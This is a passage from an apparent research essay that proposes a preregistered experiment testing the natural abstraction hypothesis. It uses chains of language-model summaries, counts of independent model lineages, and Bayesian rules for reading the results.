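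Agreement between people and language models is weaker evidence for a shared abstraction because the models learned from people's writing, even though people differ from models far more than models differ from one another. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, ran five chain experiments with ChatGPT-3 using material from earlier studies of people. Like people, the model favoured content that was social, negative, related to threats, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content is widespread in the training data.

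This is why human chains rank below separate corpora in the table. If people and models both keep the threat when they summarize a story about a flood, the models may have learned that preference from people. Human chains are more useful for testing whether an end state matches what people find important, which is the human-compatibility part of the hypothesis. They can also reveal habits that only models have.

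There are already signs of such habits. Gemini's chains made emotional texts calmer, although people tend to pass on emotional texts more readily. They also moved cautious and confident texts towards a moderate level of confidence, which Ghafouri and Ferrara contrast with the one-directional changes seen in human chains. Gemini also muted negative emotions, whereas ChatGPT-3 favoured negative content. The models, texts and instructions all differed, so the cause of this difference is unclear, but researchers shouldn't assume that every model has the same habits.

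For a fair comparison with models, people should summarise with the text in view, to the same length and for the same imagined reader. Bartlett's participants relied on memory, whereas models are given the previous text. Researchers also have to make sure that people write the summaries themselves. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers, they suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline. Supervising the sessions would reduce this risk, and using chains recorded before language models existed would avoid it.

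### Counting lineages

A *lineage* is a group of models that share training data or an ancestor, or that were trained on one another's output. Running more chains with the same models gives a more precise estimate of how those models behave, but almost no further evidence about whether other minds would behave the same way, which is what the natural abstraction hypothesis is about.

Suppose researchers want to estimate how often the colour of the silt survives in general. They run n chains in each of m independent lineages. If the survival rate varies between lineages with standard deviation σ_L, and individual results vary within a lineage with standard deviation σ_C, the standard error of the average is

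√(σ_L²/m + σ_C²/(mn)).

Extra chains reduce only the second term. If σ_L is 20 percentage points and σ_C is 50, the results are:

| Lineages | Total chains | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 7.2 points |

Nine thousand more chains make almost no difference, while four more lineages help considerably at no extra cost in chains.

The formula assumes that the lineages are independent. If every two models have a correlation of ρ in what they keep, m models are worth only

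m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The figures from Kim and colleagues give a rough sense of scale. On HELM, models agreed on 60 per cent of their joint errors when chance would give a third, which is 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement on errors is not the same as correlation between summaries, but if ρ were also 0.4, ten models would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5.

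Alternating chains use up lineages quickly. Each pair needs two, and no two pairs should share a model, so four lineages give two independent pairs. Suppose researchers predict that each pair will keep the colour more often than the deaths. If there were no real difference and either result were equally likely, all four pairs from eight lineages would match the prediction by chance 6.25 per cent of the time. For five pairs from ten lineages, the figure would be about 3.1 per cent. When one model dominates a pair, the result may reflect only that model's lineage.

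Finding ten independent lineages could be hard, and researchers can't rely on developers' names to identify them. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Researchers could run the same check on every candidate model before starting the chains, and count two models with nearly identical errors as one lineage.

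## Which results would favour the hypothesis and which would count against it

Without agreed rules for interpreting the results, either side could explain away almost any of them. Critics could attribute agreement to shared habits, and defenders could blame disagreement on weak models. Researchers can limit this by combining the controls in one experiment and publishing, before they run it, what they will conclude from each outcome.

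### A full protocol

The following design is a proposal. Nobody is known to have run it, and its pass marks are only illustrative.

Researchers write 40 reports of about 1,024 words each on invented events that a reader from any period would understand, such as floods, fires and shipwrecks. The reports form 20 nearly identical pairs, and the two reports in each pair describe the same event but differ in four facts, which follow the two-by-two design of redundancy and convention. In half of the pairs, the researchers swap which facts they repeat, so sometimes the number of deaths appears in every paragraph and the cause only once.

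Four models, each from a different family, write the summaries. A and B are leading models from two developers. C and D are smaller models that the researchers train themselves, C on text printed before 1900 and D on recent letters, forum posts and transcripts. C and D therefore share no training documents, although A and B probably share some with each of them. Each model writes some chains alone, and every pair of models also writes chains by taking turns, in both orders.

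| Element | Number |
|---|---|
| Source reports | 40 |
| Single-model chains | 4 |
| Alternating chains, counting both orders | 12 |
| Compression schedules | 3 |
| Repetitions | 5 |
| Total chains (40 × 16 × 3 × 5) | 9,600 |
| Model calls at 20 steps per chain | 192,000 |

Every chain reaches 64 words by one of three routes, which together test path independence:

- **Single cut:** straight to 64 words, then 19 more steps at that length.
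- **Halvings:** 512, 256, 128 and 64 words, then 16 more steps at 64.
- **Late cut:** 813, 645, 512 and 64 words, then 16 more steps at 64.

The first summaries in the single-cut chains also serve as the one-step baseline, so no extra summaries are needed. Each model writes the first 64-word summary in four kinds of chain, one where it works alone and one with each of its three partners. This gives 20 one-step summaries per model for every report.

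A judge model from an unrelated family then reads the texts at steps 1, 4, 12, 19 and 20, and infers the four facts one at a time. By step 4, the texts on all three routes have reached 64 words. In an alternating chain, steps 19 and 20 provide one text from each model. Judging takes another 192,000 calls, as many as producing the chains.

For the handover test, the researchers take one final text from each of the 480 alternating chains on the halving route. The two models that produced the text and a third model each continue it alone for ten steps, which adds 14,400 calls.

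The main comparison is a matching test within each pair of twins. The researchers take the end state that A and B produced from one twin and try to pick out the end state that C and D produced from the same twin. They choose between two end states, one for each twin, so a guess is right half the time. With one trial per pair, guessing would produce 15 or more correct matches out of 20 about 2.1 per cent of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, the chance of reaching that mark is also 80 per cent, but if it is 70 per cent, the chance is only 42 per cent. The researchers repeat the test with C's and D's single-model chains, because those two models share no training documents.

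Before the first summary, the researchers should publish:

- the model versions, prompts, decoding settings and permitted lengths, with a rule for texts that fall outside them;
- the four facts in each report, the division into paragraphs, and a survey of human summaries that shows which facts are conventional;
- the steps at which they will compare texts, and a test of whether a chain has settled, such as keeping at least 95 per cent of the facts between steps 12 and 20;
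- the judge, its questions and the number of verdicts that people will check;
- the reading tests that a model must pass before its chains count;
- the comparisons that will decide the result, with their pass marks.

The last item matters because four models can be split into two pairs in three ways: A and B against C and D, A and C against B and D, and A and D against B and C. Researchers who tried all three comparisons and reported the best would pass by luck more than 2.1 per cent of the time.

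One possible pass mark for redundancy is that, among facts that summaries usually omit, those that every paragraph reveals have a survival rate at least 20 percentage points higher than those that appear only once. This would have to hold for C and for D separately.

### Reading each result

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner divide the hypothesis more finely than Wentworth does. Four of their claims matter for reading the results:

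- **Shared set.** Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same fairly small set of abstractions.
- **Discreteness.** The abstractions in this set are roughly separate from one another.
- **Learnability.** A general-purpose system can learn any of them once it needs to, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples.
- **Redundancy.** Natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry.

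| Result | Likely reading | Verdict | Sub-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs agree on what is specific to each source, redundant facts survive more often, and both findings hold for C and D | The structure of the source guides what different models keep | Favours | Shared set and redundancy |
| Every source ends in the same text | The models' defaults have replaced the source | Uninformative | None |
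| Each family settles on different content from the same source | The model determines what survives | Opposes | Shared set |
| A and B agree, but C and D do not | Overlapping training data produced the agreement | Opposes | Shared set |
| End states follow the model with the strongest pull | One model dominates its partner | Uninformative | None |
| Content keeps changing for all 20 steps | The chain is too short, or it has no plateau | Uninformative | None |

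Even the favourable result would not show whether the abstractions are discrete, because two chains can agree closely without drawing on a list of separate concepts. It would also provide little evidence about whether the abstractions are compatible with human ones.

End states that are stable but differ between model families are the clearest evidence against a shared set of abstractions. Defenders can reasonably reply that minds learn *subsets* of the same abstractions, so two models could keep different subsets. Researchers can test this reply if defenders first say how large the set is. Suppose a report contains 40 facts and each end state contains eight of them. If the eight were drawn at random from all 40, two end states would share 1.6 facts on average. If they were drawn from a natural set of 12, two end states would share 5.3 on average and always at least four, because 8 + 8 is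 four more than 12. If the set had 30 members, they would share only 2.1 on average and might share none, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

People disagree about how many natural abstractions there are. *Natural Abstractions* mentions a suggestion by Charlie Steiner, another alignment writer, that there may be too many very similar ones for them to be useful. A defender who accepts a very large number can explain nearly any disagreement between models, but can no longer expect much agreement.

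If A and B agree while C and D don't, the cause might be that C and D are small and read badly. To check this, the researchers could add a fifth model, E, the same size as C and trained on the same documents, but with a different architecture. If C and E agree while C and D don't, small size and poor reading can't explain the difference. Running E alone on every report and route would take 600 more chains, or 12,000 calls.

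A collapse to one default shows that the models' own tendencies have erased the source's influence by step 20. It doesn't show what the models would have kept from the source under gentler conditions. The texts at step 4 or step 12 might still differ by source, and researchers can use them if they specified those steps in advance. If they choose the best step afterwards, they will probably find some agreement at one of the five checkpoints.

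The handover test identifies dominance, and researchers should give separate verdicts for the tone of a summary and for its facts.

A chain that keeps losing information throughout an experiment would not contradict the Telephone Theorem, which does not specify how soon the loss must level off. Steady loss with no plateau would be weak evidence against the claim that abstractions are discrete, since discrete abstractions should make some stretches of the chain more stable than others. It would be stronger evidence only if defenders of the hypothesis had predicted in advance how long a plateau would last.

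### How far a result should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows why the controls are worth running. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis and 0.5 to the view that shared habits explain any agreement. After seeing a result, the reader multiplies each probability by the chance of that result under the corresponding view, then divides each product by the sum of the two.

Suppose that four ordinary models end with similar summaries. If this has a probability of 0.9 under the natural abstraction hypothesis and 0.8 under shared habits, the hypothesis rises to

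(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

Suppose that the agreement is specific to the source, tracks redundancy and holds for C and D. If this controlled result has a probability of 0.7 under the hypothesis and 0.1 under shared habits, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

| Result | Probability under the hypothesis | Probability under shared habits | Hypothesis afterwards |
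|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Models do not agree | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Controlled test succeeds | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| Controlled test fails | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

These probabilities are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If shared habits would produce the controlled result 40 per cent of the time instead of 10, success would raise the hypothesis's probability only to 0.64. Each side should therefore write down its own probabilities before the experiment.

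Assigning a probability to each result under both views also makes a failure harder to excuse. If success in the controlled test would strongly support the hypothesis, failure must count against it at least somewhat. If defenders say that a failure isn't evidence either way, they are treating it as equally likely under the hypothesis and under shared habits, with a probability of, say, 0.9. Success then had a probability of 0.1 under either view, so it wouldn't have been evidence for the hypothesis.

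The same reasoning applies to a critic who says, after a success, that shared habits would have produced it anyway. That critic has raised the probability of success if the hypothesis is false from 0.1 to about 0.7, and must accept that a failure would have counted as much against shared habits as against the hypothesis.

There may also be more than two explanations. The weaker convergent abstraction hypothesis, which attributes shared concepts to similar pressures, might predict the controlled result just as strongly as Wentworth's hypothesis does. If a reader initially gives the weaker hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and shared habits 0.4, a success raises Wentworth's hypothesis to 0.76 instead of 0.875, and raises the weaker one from 0.1 to 0.15.

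Two successes with independent sets of models would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.98. A second success with the same four model families would add much less evidence.

### Whether anything is left to refute

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) most directly makes the complaint that the hypothesis can survive any failed test. It argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar, and that defenders can explain away any difference. For example, they can attribute a system's lack of a concept of blue to its black-and-white camera, or a tarantula's lack of a concept of Bulgaria to its brain.

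Its main example is a thought experiment about a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. An agent moves a cursor around the grid and can change the colour of the square it is on. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably divide the grid into top and bottom rather than follow a separate rule for every square. An otherwise identical agent scores points for a white border and a black centre, so it will probably divide the grid into border and centre. The two agents have the same world, senses and memory, but their different goals lead them to different abstractions.

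The essay says that if defenders require similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, they come close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems share abstractions if they are exactly alike.

A defender who replied to the essay agreed that the systems need mostly the same environment, but not that they need similar senses, constraints or goals. The defender said that very different senses make convergence depend on greater ability. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. The defender called a lack of convergence across different constraints or goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided the systems have fairly general abilities.

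A system could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but that might take exponentially more computing power or data. It could also use a bad abstraction, but its predictions would be worse. On this view, a system has to use natural abstractions to reason both efficiently and correctly, whatever its goal.

Summary chains can test part of that commitment. Researchers could ask A to write for farmers and B to write for insurers, then check whether both still keep the redundant facts. Running all 12 alternating chains with such instructions on a single route would take 48,000 calls. But a 64-word summary has room for only a few of a model's abstractions, and the information bottleneck shows that even ideal summarisers can rightly keep different facts for different readers.

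Defenders of the hypothesis can say in advance that success is unlikely. Suppose they give it a probability of 0.2, while critics who believe in shared habits give it 0.02. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, success would raise that to 0.91 and failure would lower it only to 0.45. Defenders could then fairly treat a failure as minor, because they stated the odds before they saw the data.

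The essay also reports a suggestion that small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, so a large change would require enormously different goals. Researchers could apply the same idea to training data by plotting agreement against the amount of data two models share, which would give a graded result instead of a pass or fail. If agreement falls from 0.65 for heavily overlapping data to 0.60 for separate data, the source probably matters more than the training. If it falls to 0.25, shared data explains most of the agreement.

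Another defender, replying to the same essay, said the hypothesis is true under a restricted set of assumptions and that the question is how restricted they are. This version is harder to refute with one experiment, but the defender agreed that finding that different AI systems do not represent reality in similar ways would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### Weak models

Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly argue that a summary is useful evidence only if the model that wrote it understood the report. The researchers can address this by using the reading tests to exclude any model that scores below a set mark, such as 95 per cent, on questions about the four facts.

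Defenders of the hypothesis shouldn't raise the standard once a model has passed it. They would also struggle to argue that the hypothesis doesn't cover language models. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth's working guess was that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Neural networks fit this description well, because they spread their computation over many units and training improves them in small steps. The hypothesis also needs to cover language models to help with alignment.

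Defenders may still predict that agreement will grow as models improve, but shared habits could produce the same trend. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, which better knowledge of the world can't easily explain. Growing agreement would therefore favour the hypothesis only if the models increasingly agreed on redundant facts, not just on conventional ones.

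### Whether naturalness belongs to the system

The most fundamental reply is that a test of minds can't refute a claim about the world. John Wentworth (2025) illustrates this in *The Plan* with a box of gas. Even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty about a real gas, so after a short time it could predict the motion no better than someone who knew only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth regards this limit as a property of the gas itself because it applies equally to a person, an alien or a machine with a radically different mind.

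On this view, energy would still be a natural abstraction of the gas even if no language model mentioned it. Likewise, the cause of a flood might be the right summary of a report even if no chain of summaries kept it.

Critics can answer that this defends only part of the hypothesis. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth also states that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same concepts. Finding minds that use substantially different concepts could refute that claim. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar distinction with gravity. General relativity may be the objectively correct account, but an agent might never learn it because it lacks the mathematics or doesn't need it. Someone who falls back on the claim that objective abstractions exist must still show that minds will use them.

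Wentworth describes two lines of research, territory-first and mind-first. In the first, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suit them, as in the gas example. In the second, they train different kinds of network on data from the physical world, ideally images or video, and examine whether the networks converge in what they represent and how they represent it. He says the mind-first line is much less developed, and that natural latents explain a good deal about which information has to pass between parts of a system but much less about how a mind would represent it.

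*Natural Abstractions* adds that no theorem in the programme yet implies that different systems will converge. A failed experiment would therefore count against the expectation that they will, but it would not refute the existing theorems.

Researchers can still make it harder for defenders to blame a failed test on the system by choosing one whose natural latent is known in advance. In the report with forty gauge readings, that latent is the river's height. If capable models understand the readings but settle on unrelated quantities, defenders can't say that the system had no natural abstraction or that it was a different one. The result would count against convergence but wouldn't be evidence for or against abstractability. A success would support only convergence, because the researchers had already made sure that a compact summary existed.

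Defenders might instead object to the choice of parts. *Natural Abstractions* shows how much this choice matters using the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a central point. If we describe them by their positions, we can tell from either position which side the other particle is on, so the description contains redundant information. The redundancy disappears if we describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Physicists often use both descriptions.

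In a physical system, defenders of the hypothesis can argue that nearness in space gives a sensible way to divide the system into parts. A report has no such division, because its author decides where the paragraphs begin. Someone could see which facts survived and then divide the text in a way that makes them redundant. The researchers must therefore publish their division before they see the results, along with any second division they plan to test, such as single sentences.

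### Summaries and internal concepts

Wentworth's hypothesis concerns the structures inside a mind, so its defenders can argue that summaries are the wrong thing to measure. A model might represent the colour of the silt while reading but omit it from the summary because it was told to give the important points. Similarly, in the experiment with invented languages, Sonnet could use a grammar much better than it could explain it.

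Defenders of the hypothesis can dismiss a failure by arguing that models with the same internal concepts may write different summaries. The best answer from critics is that models with different concepts may also write the same summaries. Defenders who dismiss a failure this way must therefore give up most of the support they would have drawn from a success.

Examining the models' internal representations could help, but the researchers need to choose the test carefully. They might train a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether it has just read about grey or red silt. Almost any competent model would pass, because the word was in the text, so defenders of the hypothesis could use this test to explain away every failure. A stricter test would check whether different models group the same reports together internally. If the groupings agreed while the end states differed,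 the difference would probably lie in how the models write. If the groupings also differed, defenders could no longer attribute the different end states to writing alone.

In both tests, a fact should count as surviving only if the judge can read it from the summary. A trace that only a statistical analysis of thousands of summaries could detect isn't enough, because the hypothesis matters for alignment only if it is fairly easy to translate between two minds' concepts. *Natural Abstractions* shows how information can be kept but hard to recover, using the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Applying it to a report would destroy no information, yet nobody could recover the cause of the flood from the result.

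The judge should not be too literal, either. A reader commenting on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that distance is a plausible natural abstraction but the metre is not, since different cultures invented different units. If one summary gives the river's height as eight feet and another gives it as 2.4 metres, the judge should count them as agreeing.

Critics can also object that text chains measure norms of communication, such as reporting deaths and leaving out the colour of mud, and that even a perfect experiment would reveal only what writers think readers want. Defenders can answer that useful norms develop because they help readers predict events. To test this, researchers could use the invented world where the colour of the silt determines which roads stay open, and ask the models for both a news summary and notes that help a program predict a later account of the flood.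 If the colour survives only in the notes, the models had picked up on its importance, and news conventions kept it out of the summary.

Critics could also attribute a success to the way all the models learn. In a comment on *The Plan*, a reader argued that training by small steps strongly limits what a network can find. If a solution has 1,000 parts that help only when all are in place, the number of training steps needed to find it is exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn it in useful chunks of no more than 50 parts, the number is exponential only in 50. The reader had not worked out the mathematics in detail, but the point is plausible, and it applies to C and D as much as to A and B. Agreement among the four would therefore be stronger evidence about minds that learn this way than about others.

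Another reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind, even if concepts of physical things do not. Success on pairs about floods and shipwrecks wouldn't answer this objection. If defenders want to apply the result to human values, some of the 20 pairs should concern betrayals, jokes or promises, and the researchers should report the results for those pairs separately.

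### Replies to rule out before the data arrive

Both sides should agree on how to treat the likely replies before anyone runs a chain.

| Later reply | Who might give it | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "The models were too weak." | Defenders | The reading tests and the pass mark |
| "The models used different subsets." | Defenders | The size of the shared set and the least overlap it allows |
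| "The abstraction lies in the system." | Defenders | The known latent, and that the test concerns convergence |
| "The text had the wrong parts." | Defenders | The division of each report |
| "A summary is not an internal concept." | Defenders | The internal test that could overrule the summaries |
| "The models share a habit." | Critics | How separate the training data must be |
| "Summaries only follow conventions." | Critics | Which facts are conventional, from human summaries |
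| "Another quantity would explain it." | Critics | The rival quantities to measure |

Some later objections may be valid. For example, a developer might change a model halfway through the experiment, or human checks of a sample might show that the judge often misreads negative sentences. The researchers should then rerun the affected chains or verdicts. Whoever decides which to rerun should not be able to see which result each one favours.
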